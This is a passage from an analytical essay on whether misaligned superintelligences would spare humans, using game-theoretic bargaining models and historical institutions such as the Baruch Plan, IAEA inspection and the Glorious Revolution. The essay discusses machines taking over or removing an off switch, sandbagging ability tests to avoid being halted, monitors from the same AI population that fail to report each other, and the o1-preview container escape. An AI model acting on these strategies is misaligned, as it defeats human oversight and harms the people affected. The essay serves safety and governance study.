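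The machine's choice depends on its patience. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts today on a unit it will receive next year. Skimming forever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Stealing everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that skimming is at least as good when *T* ≥ (1 − δ)*S* + δ*s*, or

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 3, the machine gains 4 units this year by stealing everything and loses 3 in every later year. It holds back if 7δ ≥ 4, which means a discount factor of at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

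| Discount factor | Value of skimming | Value of stealing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 13 |
| 4/7 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 37 |

A machine with very good investments could fail this condition without being careless about the future, even though the threshold of 4/7 seems low. A person with that discount factor would want 75% interest to wait a year. But if the machine's factories double in size every year, a unit stolen today becomes two units next year, so the machine values next year's unit at only half of today's. It would then steal everything, unless human output was also growing fast.

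The chance to leave also protects people less than it first seems. It won't deter an impatient machine, which can rob them before they go and cares little about what it loses afterwards. Leaving also helps only if a rival would take less from them, perhaps because it is kinder or wants fewer resources. Even then, people can't take fixed assets with them, such as a zinc mine.

### A patient monopolist

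People may have nowhere to go, either because one machine is far stronger than the rest or because the machines are working together. Thompson thinks a machine would then tax people instead of robbing them. The same condition applies, with *T* now standing for the yearly tax. Stealing everything still reduces the machine's later income, because people who have lost everything produce less and have little reason to produce more.

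The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who was struck by the popularity of a Chinese warlord in the 1920s. The warlord taxed people heavily, but they preferred him to roving bandits, who had no reason to leave anything behind. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be more patient than any warlord, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might even limit its own power, for instance by fixing its tax rate, since people work harder when they know what they can keep.

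A machine's long life doesn't protect people if the machine expects to lose its territory. Suppose it has a discount factor of 0.95 but sees a 45% chance each year that another machine will drive it out. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.52, and in the example above it steals everything. Rivalry between machines can therefore hurt people who are stuck on land the machines are fighting over, even though it helps people who can move from one machine to another.

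Thompson accepts that even a secure and patient monopolist might enslave people, giving them food, healthcare and schooling only as far as these raised their output. His model gives a reason to expect humans to survive, but most people would want much more than survival.

Patience also makes a machine dangerous while humans can still switch it off. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov considers a machine that earns one unit per step and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. If the machine is patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, cooperation is worth about 50 units to it and taking over is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the process, so it gains from any takeover in which it loses less than about 49. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth 9.2 and taking over at most 9, so it cooperates. Saklakov assumes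 that a takeover always succeeds, which makes it more attractive than it would be in practice. His result is compatible with Thompson's, because a patient machine might first remove the off switch and then tax people moderately.

Some researchers have proposed building AI that cares only about the near future, so that it has less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI of this kind would have no reason to leave people anything. Judging by Saklakov's figures, the proposal seems to make more sense while the off switch still works.

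### Payment in advance

In the bleakest of Thompson's cases, a machine has only one opportunity to take anything, perhaps because many machines have weak claims to the same zinc, so it would gain nothing later by sparing people now. People can still protect themselves by mining only what they need for their own use, which leaves almost nothing to steal.

The machine can then ignore people and do something else, which is worth *I*, or pay them now for zinc that they will mine later. The trade is worth *E* to the machine, and β is the discount factor for the wait. The machine pays in advance if β*E* ≥ *I*, or β ≥ *I*/*E*. If the trade is worth 8 and the alternative 2, β has to be at least 0.25. This condition is separate from the one for skimming and taxing. If the machine doesn't meet it, it leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

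Thompson adapted this from Peter Leeson's research on west-central Africa before colonial rule. Armed traders could easily have robbed the villagers they visited. The villagers kept little worth stealing, and the traders gave them goods on credit, to be repaid later in products such as ivory and rubber.

The game doesn't let the machine take back its payment, though a real machine might try. Payments that people use up, such as food or medical treatment, would be safer than gold. The game also doesn't let the machine force people to mine, although Thompson's discussion of slavery allows for forced labour elsewhere. If the machine could force them, refusing to work would be a much weaker threat.

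Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when humans can't impose credible sanctions, humans can't leave, and the machine is impatient. If he is right, catastrophe is less likely than many writers on AI safety suppose. But sanctions, exit and patience are not independent safeguards, because in his own model the ability to leave prevents robbery only if the machine is patient.

### Mohseni's bargain

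Mohseni begins with the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. An acceptable deal has to give each side at least that much, but it can leave either side with less than it had before they met. A shopkeeper may pay gangsters for "protection" to avoid broken windows, even though he was better off before they came. People could similarly accept a peaceful deal with machines because refusing would be worse, and still have less than they had before AI.

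In the model, humans and a machine divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans had all of it, and their welfare was 0.632 on the model's scale. AI makes the resources humans use more productive, so they need only a share *x* to be as well off as before. If resources become ten times as productive, *x* is 0.1. The machine's capability, κ, is how much it can produce towards its own goal with the whole unit. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of that output it could still produce without human help, and ranges from 0 for a machine that can't work without people to 1 for one that doesn't need them.

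Suppose the machine doesn't care about people and has nothing to fear from them. If it gives them a share *h* of the resources in return for their help, it produces κ(1 − *h*), where κ is its capability. If it keeps all the resources and works without their help, it produces κθ, where θ is the fraction of its output it could produce alone. It will therefore never give them a share larger than 1 − θ. A machine that could produce 70% of its output alone would give up at most 30% of the resources. Since κ cancels out of the comparison, making the machine a thousand times more capable doesn't change the limit unless it also becomes more independent.

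People can raise the limit if they can damage the machine. If a conflict would reduce its output by a fraction γ, the machine will give up as much as 1 − θ + γ to avoid one. But a threat of a fixed size matters less to a bigger machine. If people can destroy 5 units of output, that is half the output of a machine with a κ of 10, but only 0.5% of the output of one with a κ of 1,000. When neither machine needs people, the threat is enough to secure a 10% share from the smaller machine but not from the larger one.

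People may also get much less than the limit. A machine with enough bargaining power can push them down to their disagreement point, or to whatever keeps them working if that is higher, even if the machine depends on them completely. In one of Mohseni's illustrations, people need a third of the resources to match their pre-AI welfare. A deal that gives them this much remains possible until the machine's independence reaches 0.67, but they start getting less at about 0.34 because the machine's bargaining power also grows. He chose these figures to show how the model works, not to predict when this would happen.

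### What competition can and cannot do

Several superintelligences might bid against each other for human help. If people can work with only one of them, the winner produces κ(1 − *h*) and each loser produces κθ. The machines therefore raise their offers until winning is no better than losing, which happens when *h* reaches 1 − θ, the same limit as before.

| Independence of the machines | Most that competition can give people | Enough if they need 10%? |
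|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 20% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 5% | No |
| 1 | 0% | No |

A second machine bidding for what people supply can help them a great deal, because a single machine might offer almost nothing. But if the first two really compete, more bidders add nothing. Mohseni points out that competition affects the price of what people supply but doesn't create demand for it. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party and offer no more than one machine would.

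People can lose even this much by competing with each other. If several similar groups can supply what a machine needs, each will undercut the others until the supplier gets no more than it would have without a deal. Payment in advance has the same problem. Thompson treats humanity as a single producer, but in practice a refusal to mine zinc would fail if one country kept mining.

A group that controls something scarce, such as the supply of advanced chips, would do much better. Mohseni gives an example in which 5% of the population controls what the machine depends on. Even if the machine doesn't care about people, this elite stays better off than it was before AI until the machine is 92% independent. For everyone else to stay better off, the machine has to care a lot about people when it is only half independent. The difference comes from his assumption that ordinary people bargain from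 a weaker position and would suffer more in a conflict. That assumption seems realistic, and it means that control over chips could protect the people who have it without protecting anyone else.

### How much a machine would have to care

When θ reaches 1, trade gives the machine no reason to leave people anything, so it has to care about them. In Mohseni's model, the machine gives human welfare a weight of α and its own goal a weight of 1 − α. Leaving people the share *x* costs it κ*x* of its own output and raises human welfare from 0 to 0.632. It is willing to do this only if 0.632α is greater than (1 − α)κ*x*, so α has to be above

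κ*x*/(κ*x* + 0.632).

| Capability, κ | Minimum α if *x* stays at 0.1 | Minimum α if *x* falls to 1/κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The figures depend on the units for human welfare and machine output, so a machine at 0.94 is not "94% aligned" in any everyday sense. The important thing is whether the figures rise, and they do in the middle column because people keep needing a tenth of the resources while the machine finds ever more valuable uses for that tenth. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals.

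In the last column, resources become more productive for people as fast as the machine becomes more capable. People then need a smaller and smaller share, κ*x* stays at 1, and the minimum stays at 0.61. If the machine also has all the bargaining power, the minimum is higher, about 0.73, but it still doesn't increase as the machine becomes more capable.

Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Technology helps people live well on less, but they will always need some food, land and energy. Some goals have a natural end, such as keeping a factory clean, while insatiable ones, such as proving as many theorems as possible, can absorb any amount of computing power. Mohseni also solved his model for thousands of combinations of figures. When the machines were independent, bargained hard and could hurt people badly, the typical α they needed was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without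 such goals.

Even a machine with modest goals would have to care about people somewhat to let them keep the power to correct it, since a correction might stop it from reaching its goals. Better oversight makes that power harder to keep, because the more likely people are to use it, the more the machine has to care about them before it will let them keep it.

### The approach to independence

People could stop AI development while they still have leverage. In Mohseni's model, they choose between keeping today's deal and allowing a more capable and independent machine, which would then renegotiate from a stronger position. If they expect to do worse, they halt development, even if the new machine could have made both sides richer. This is the commitment problem that Goldstein describes, and a promise that the machine couldn't break would solve it. People would do best to secure that promise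 early, because the terms of a later one would reflect the machine's greater strength.

Making the machine care a little more about people can increase this waste. In Mohseni's worked example, people halt needlessly in 65% of situations if the machine doesn't care about them at all (α = 0), and in 86% if α is 0.8. A fairly kind machine gives people a better deal now, so they have more to lose later. The needless halts end only when α passes about 0.995.

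To halt at the right time, people also have to know how capable the machine is. If they stop any machine that does too well on a test, every highly capable machine that values being allowed to continue has a reason to do badly, even one that cares about people. If continuing is worth 100 units to a machine and testers catch 30% of those that hide their ability, hiding is worthwhile if it sets the machine back by less than 70 units. Both weak and strong machines then get low scores, and catching a machine hiding its ability doesn't show that it is misaligned. This result assumes that highly capable machines are fairly rare.

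Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can deliberately underperform on ability tests when someone sets them up to do so, though this is not evidence that such hiding is common. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Rival machines could also expose each other, as Brin hopes, though a machine that explained how a rival had cheated on the test might reveal a good deal about its own abilities.

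Misaligned machines could also become more numerous. Suppose aligned machines leave 10% of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch 30% of the misaligned machines and take half their resources, the average loss is 15%. This is more than the 10% that aligned machines give away, so the misaligned ones die out. If the monitors catch only 15%, the average loss is 7.5% and the misaligned machines spread. The more aligned machines give away, the easier they are to displace. If they left 20% to people, catching 30% of the misaligned machines would no longer be enough, because the average loss would still be only 15%.

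If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. In the example with the better monitors, misaligned machines die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore wants monitors from outside the population they watch.

Machines that care about people would each prefer that another machine paid to protect them, and the ones that paid would fall behind, much as Hendrycks expects of systems that spend more on human welfare. This weakens Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that if a tenth of a large number of superintelligences shared human values, that tenth would take humanity's side. Friendly machines might protect people better by spending the money on catching selfish machines.

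### Is human output still worth having?

The two models are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In both, a machine that doesn't care about people leaves them something because they can hurt it or produce something it wants. Thompson and Mohseni differ in what they assume without proof. Thompson assumes that human output will stay worth having, while Mohseni assumes that machines will stop needing it.

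Thompson's formula shows how much depends on this. In the example with *S* at 10 and *T* at 6, *s* was only 3 because people were assumed to flee or produce less after a theft. But if the machine's robots can work the mines, *s* goes up. The table changes only *s*.

| Yearly income after taking everything, *s* | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
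| 6 or more | No discount factor is high enough |

If the machine can get 6 units a year from the mines by itself, it has no reason to leave the mines to people who pay it 6 units a year, however patient it is. The machine's patience protects people only if they can make more for it from their resources than it could make from those resources by itself.

Thompson expects people to stay useful because of comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein illustrate with a tax lawyer. Comparative advantage correctly explains how to divide work between parties who both continue to exist, but it doesn't show that the stronger party gains by letting the weaker one keep its resources.

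Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates comparative advantage with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, which takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50 without trade. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. Both save time, even though Freedonia makes both products faster.

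Suppose the two countries share a limited supply of electricity, and an hour of work uses the same amount in each. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work, while cutting off Sylvania would give Freedonia enough electricity for 45 more hours. Comparative advantage still holds, but Freedonia would do far better by ending the trade and taking Sylvania's electricity.

A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means only that θ is below 1. If human help adds 2% to a machine's output, people can sell that help, but not for 10% of the resources.

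Thompson's assumption seems reasonable for a machine that still relies on people to run mines and chip factories. That reliance could last for years, because robots and factories take time to build even if a superintelligence designs them in a day. Mohseni's assumption seems better for a superintelligence with its own industry. He allows that people might keep finding new tasks that machines need them for, as they have in the past, but it is hard to think of many such tasks once a machine surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking. Mohseni suggests tracking how much of AI's labour, chips and power still requires humans, which could warn people of the change earlier than tests of ability that machines have a reason to fail.

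Thompson briefly considers a machine that doesn't rely on people for anything. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. He thinks people might be able to pay it to stop, but that wouldn't work if they had nothing of value to the machine.

### Living apart

A self-sufficient machine might leave people alone. In comments defending his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence they become easier to harm, but machines also have less to gain by harming them, because people can no longer get in the machines' way. He compares this to how most people today think about hunter-gatherers, who are no obstacle to anyone's plans but might be if they ran the major governments.

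The history behind this comparison is less reassuring. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* also predicts that people and AI will live together peacefully, but it notes that settlers, who mostly wanted land, wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures through violence and population replacement.

Two peoples of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean fared very differently after the British arrived. In 1858 Britain built a prison settlement on land where several thousand Great Andamanese lived. Disease, fighting and the loss of their forests reduced them to 19 people by 1961. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island nearby that has little outsiders want, still hunt and gather there. Indian law also forbids anyone to approach the island, so a powerful state protects them too.

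Barnett recognises that people kill wild animals by clearing forests, even when they don't see the animals as a threat. He gives three reasons why humans might fare better than those animals. Humans can negotiate and keep agreements. They might upgrade themselves, for instance by moving their minds onto computers. And machines might protect weaker agents because each machine expects to be overtaken by newer models, much as people support rules that protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.

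Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers that rules like these work among humans because almost everyone cares about following them. Selfish machines would obey only rules that somebody enforced, and the enforcers would be selfish too. He also thinks the machines would notice that they could all gain by dividing up what people own. People might then accept worse and worse terms to avoid a war. Barnett concedes that machines might extort people, but he expects the economy to grow so much that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, with enough for a comfortable retirement. Mohseni's model directly challenges this, because a machine that doesn't care about people has no reason to pay for their retirement, even if growth makes it cheap.

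### A little sunlight

In September 2024, about three months before Barnett's comment, Yudkowsky had argued against a similar idea, that superintelligences will spare Earth because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. In his view, the small loss doesn't give the machine a reason to leave the gap. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

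Machines can't easily avoid this conflict by going elsewhere. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, which makes it the obvious source of material and energy for a growing machine. Using the Sun this way could deprive Earth of light even if no machine touched the planet.

In Mohseni's formula, κ*x* is the output a machine gives up by leaving people their share. If the machine's resources grow two billion times, from Earth's sunlight to all of the Sun's, *x* becomes two billion times smaller. But if each extra unit of resources is as useful to the machine as the last, κ becomes two billion times larger, and κ*x* stays the same. A machine with an insatiable goal therefore has to care about people just as much as before to leave them their share. The size of the solar system helps people only if the machine's goal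 has diminishing returns, so that the last ten-billionth of the Sun's light is worth much less to it than the first.

Yudkowsky expects that at least some machines would want all the available resources. If a company built an AI that was content with one solar panel in the woods, he argues, the company would treat it as a failure and build a more ambitious one. His evidence is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview. The model had to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer. This is good evidence that training can make AI persistent, but much weaker evidence that a machine would want unlimited resources.

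In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, Barnett argues that humans are safe as long as a machine would lose more than it gained by killing them. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it would gain even less than the little it spent. A machine that destroyed people for their atoms might also lose the trust of other machines, which could fear that they were next. This deterrent exists only if there are several machines. Other commenters replied that sufficiently advanced technology would let a machine kill people with almost no effort or resources, and that another superintelligence might object to this no more than to the crushing of a rock.

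Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, also depends partly on other countries for its safety. When rebels invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, the Organization of American States intervened and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that power-seeking agents with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. This may well be true of agents that can all defend themselves, but people without leverage would be more like Costa Rica in 1955 and would need a stronger party to take their side.

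Several commenters mention Paul Christiano's argument that a superintelligence might care about people a little. If its goal has diminishing returns, that could be enough for it to leave Earth its sunlight, which is a tiny share of the Sun's output. With several machines, however, all of them would have to be willing to do this. If each of ten machines independently has a 90% chance of being willing, the chance that all ten are is only about 35%. A single unwilling machine could put its collectors between Earth and the Sun. The others would then have to stop it, and they would have a selfish reason to do so if the collectors also blocked their own light.

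## Which institutions could hold stronger parties to the terms?

Ten machines might all agree to leave sunlight for people, but someone would have to stop any machine that went back on the agreement. As long as machines have owners, an institution can put pressure on the owners, who have to worry about voters, trade and borders. If the machines were independent, the institution would have to bind them directly, even though they could out-think its judges.

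### A stronger United Nations

Michael Bess's proposal in *Planet in Peril* is aimed at the owners of AI systems. Bess counts AI among four dangers to the whole planet, along with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and argues that competition between countries undermines every sensible plan for dealing with them. He would gradually strengthen the United Nations until it could enforce rules on all four.

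| Period | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Next 25 years | A larger Security Council, limits on the veto, more peacebuilding work for the General Assembly |
| By 2100 | An elected World Parliament, a more representative Security Council, a standing UN army |
| By 2150 | Weighted voting instead of the veto, a world constitution and court, an Office for Emerging Technologies |

The chapter *Taking the United Nations Up a Notch* describes the changes for 2100, and *Global Government in a World of Democracies and Dictatorships* describes those for 2150. National governments would still do most of the governing. As evidence that enemies can learn to share rules, Bess mentions that by the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted limited inspections of each other's military sites.

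Under weighted voting, a country's influence would reflect its population and economic power. If its weight were the average of its shares of world population and world output, the United States would have about 15% of the votes, China about 17%, and Russia, Britain and France about 2% each. Each of the five can currently veto a Security Council resolution and block any amendment to the UN Charter, so Russia, Britain and France would have to agree to give up nearly all of their voting power.

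Punishment is another weak point. *Collective Military Security and Economic Sanctions* relies on sanctions because nobody can safely use force against a great power with nuclear weapons. In extreme cases, sanctions would damage the offender's economy so badly that its citizens replaced the government. But a country whose machines supplied most of what it needed would lose less from a trade embargo, and a government with machine police would have less to fear from its citizens.

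Reforms planned for 2100 may also come far too late. In 2022 the book's *Introduction* estimated that machines were three to five decades away from strategising, adapting and competing somewhat as people do, but they already do a good deal of this. Bess does say that even partial cooperation helps, and his near-term proposals don't require a world government.

According to *The Other Path to 2100*, many scholars of international relations instead expect continued rivalry and arms races among China, the United States and Russia, with weak global institutions. There were signs of both paths in 2026. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN's forum on AI was making progress but that China hoped to build alternative institutions.

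### The Baruch Plan

Governments have considered handing a dangerous technology to an international owner before. The financier Bernard Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* to a UN commission on June 14, 1946, on behalf of the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium, and license the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

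Ownership would have made inspection easier. Since only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant in other hands would have been a clear sign of cheating, and inspectors wouldn't have had to guess what its operators intended. The Authority would also have done its own research on atomic explosives, because it could recognise misuse only if it knew as much as anyone else. Baruch's plan therefore required the Authority to be the world's leading developer of the technology it inspected.

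He wanted swift and certain punishment. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so there would be no time for long debates. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement.

Baruch's plan adapted an earlier American report, mostly written by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the earlier version relied on openness and cooperation, and Baruch added the threat of sanctions and the ban on vetoes. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with countries destroying their bombs before setting up controls. The UN commission adopted Baruch's plan by 10 votes to 0 on December 30, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan still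 needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to restrict.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) suggest in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One difficulty was that the plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, so the Americans could have learned where the uranium was and then withdrawn, keeping their bombs. Henry Wallace, a member of President Truman's cabinet, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

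Openness also conflicted with security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them a great deal about Soviet defences. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

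The conflict may be worse for AI because an inspector with full access to a model could copy it, while knowing where a reactor is doesn't let an inspector take it. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas the advantage from better AI has no obvious limit. A country that secretly broke an AI agreement might therefore keep gaining from the violation for longer than one that broke a nuclear agreement.

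### What nuclear inspectors achieved

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has a much smaller role than Baruch's Authority. It inspects nuclear material but doesn't own the world's supply. By then, as Summerscales notes, geologists had found that uranium was too common for anyone to control every mine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections.

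Much of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work is accounting. Plant operators report how much nuclear material they have, and inspectors check the figures with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency aims to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, go missing. This works fairly well at sites that inspectors know about. But in the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a complex the agency regularly visited, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work.

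Detecting a violation may not lead to prompt penalties. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium accounts. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year it tested a bomb.

The treaty is also a poor model for restraining the strong, because it doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were near-equals, limited their arsenals through separate agreements. These were easier to reach because each side could use satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling to check much of what the other did from outside its borders. A 1987 treaty banned a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

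### A jointly owned AI project

Some researchers want to revive Baruch's idea of common ownership. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member governments would enforce a ban on development by anyone else and share the benefits. Their paper sets aside the question of whether governments would agree.

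Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested a more commercial model in 2025, based on Intelsat, the organisation that eleven countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their stakes. The American member began with 61%, but the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited each member to 40% of the votes. The leading country thus gave up its majority to bring others in. However, no member could have used Intelsat's satellites to conquer the others.

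| Institution | Who votes | Who inspects | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's Authority | UN members, with no veto over punishment | The Authority | The UN, under penalties agreed beforehand |
| Nuclear inspection today | A board of 35 countries | Agency staff | The Security Council, where five countries have a veto |
| MAGIC | Member governments | Member governments, in their own territory | Member governments, in their own territory |
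| An AI project on Intelsat's model | Members, by stake | Staff from several members at every site | The other members, by cutting off access |

A jointly owned AI would need both the inspectors and the penalty in the last row, although neither comes from Intelsat. Cutting off a member's access would be quicker than a UN embargo and wouldn't need a unanimous vote, but it would fail against a member that had taken a copy of the model.

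Control of the chips could matter more than votes. If three countries each hosted a third of the project's chips, and one seized its own site, the other two would together have twice as many. Baruch likewise wanted to spread atomic plants around the world. But unlike uranium, a model can be copied to every site, so the country that seized its site would also have the whole model. The members could encrypt the model and divide the key, so that no site could start it without the other two. That safeguard would depend on the model not helping one of the hosts get around it.

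If a joint project were the only one allowed, there would no longer be several superintelligences to live with. People would be relying on the countries that ran it to restrain one another.

### Why English kings began to keep their promises

England had a similar problem with its kings, because nobody was strong enough to make them repay their debts. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe a loan of nearly £100,000 that James I raised in London in 1617, for one year at 10%. When it came due, he paid the interest but not the principal, and then he stopped paying interest too. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and didn't repay the lenders until 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to limit the number he created. He broke the promise, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

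Kings who wanted to borrow again had a reason to keep their word to lenders, but that reason was weaker when they were fighting for survival or could find another lender. Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale. People who supplied something to a superintelligence would be in much the same danger once another machine could supply it.

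In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, opponents of James II drove him out, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could examine how the Crown spent its money, and the king could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him.

North and Weingast call a constitution self-enforcing if the main parties do better by keeping to it than by breaking it, so that no stronger party is needed to enforce it. They give two reasons the English settlement worked this way. The country had already removed two kings, so the threat to remove another was believable. Parliament also gave William enough revenue to fight a major war against France, so he gained from the bargain that limited him.

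Lenders soon trusted the government much more because it had become harder for the king to cheat them. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, yet the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

North and Weingast think two things helped stop Parliament from robbing people itself. Spending needed the agreement of both Crown and Parliament, and independent courts protected property. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that additional vetoes make a government's promises more credible only when party interests are structured in certain ways. A veto protects lenders if someone who holds it is on their side. Similarly, giving each of five machines a veto over changes to human rights would protect people only if at least one of the machines would use it on their behalf.

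### When the ruler is cleverer than the enforcer

Suppose a ruler gains 10 units by breaking a promise and loses 50 if people remove it from power. The ruler will keep the promise if the chance of removal is above 20%. To remove the ruler, people must notice the breach and then act together.

| Chance that people notice | Chance that they then act together | Chance of removal | Does the ruler keep its promise? |
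|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 45% | Yes |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | No |
| 90% | 20% | 18% | No |

A superintelligence could hide what it did to lower its chance of being caught, and set people against each other to lower its chance of being punished. A larger penalty would help deter it, but people can't take more from a machine than it has.

Simple rules make breaches easier to notice. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and ordinary people could see an army. A rule that no machine may run outside a registered data centre is much easier to check than a rule against misleading voters. Simple rules also give people an agreed moment to act, so they don't have to argue about whether things have gone too far.

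Removing a ruler would be the harder part. North and Weingast think Charles I would probably have crushed his opponents if he had had a standing army at the start. James II did have one, but in 1688 William landed with about 15,000 troops, and some of James's own officers changed sides. Robot soldiers running the ruler's own software would be less likely to change sides. People would then need a rival machine that was strong enough to invade and willing, as William was, to accept limits on its power afterwards.

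AI systems also have an advantage in speed. Trivedi and colleagues point out that they can change within days, while laws and social habits take months or years. They add that people resist or leave arrangements they consider illegitimate, and that cooperation then breaks down. A clever AI ruler would therefore have some reason to treat people fairly, but only while it needed their cooperation.

The English logic would probably still apply if machines were moderately more intelligent than humans, especially if the rules are simple and several machines have reasons to enforce them. It fails once a machine can win any fight and gains nothing from being trusted.

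### Commitments made early

People could try to settle the terms while they are still strong, which would avoid some of the losses in Mohseni's model of bargaining. But an early promise is useful only if whoever made it can't easily cancel it later. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to its nonprofit parent. It removed the limit in a 2025 restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained some conditions before allowing the restructuring, so outsiders with legal power made a difference, but they didn't preserve the limit.

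Giving people something now is safer than promising it for later. A government that distributed shares in AI companies today wouldn't have to persuade those companies to pay a new tax once they were richer than the government. Shareholders would still need courts that could enforce their rights.

Machines could also help their owners break earlier agreements. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI agents willing to break the law make it harder for anyone to credibly promise what they will do after building very capable AI. For example, two leading countries might agree not to race each other, but neither could rely on the agreement if the other's AI would readily help evade it. In the past, an official could expose this kind of cheating by refusing to take part or telling a journalist, but an obedient machine would do neither.

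### Monitors from outside

The outside monitors that Mohseni wants could be people, but people have loyalties too. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts.

Changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where the law required factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors hired this way often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories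 they audited polluted less.

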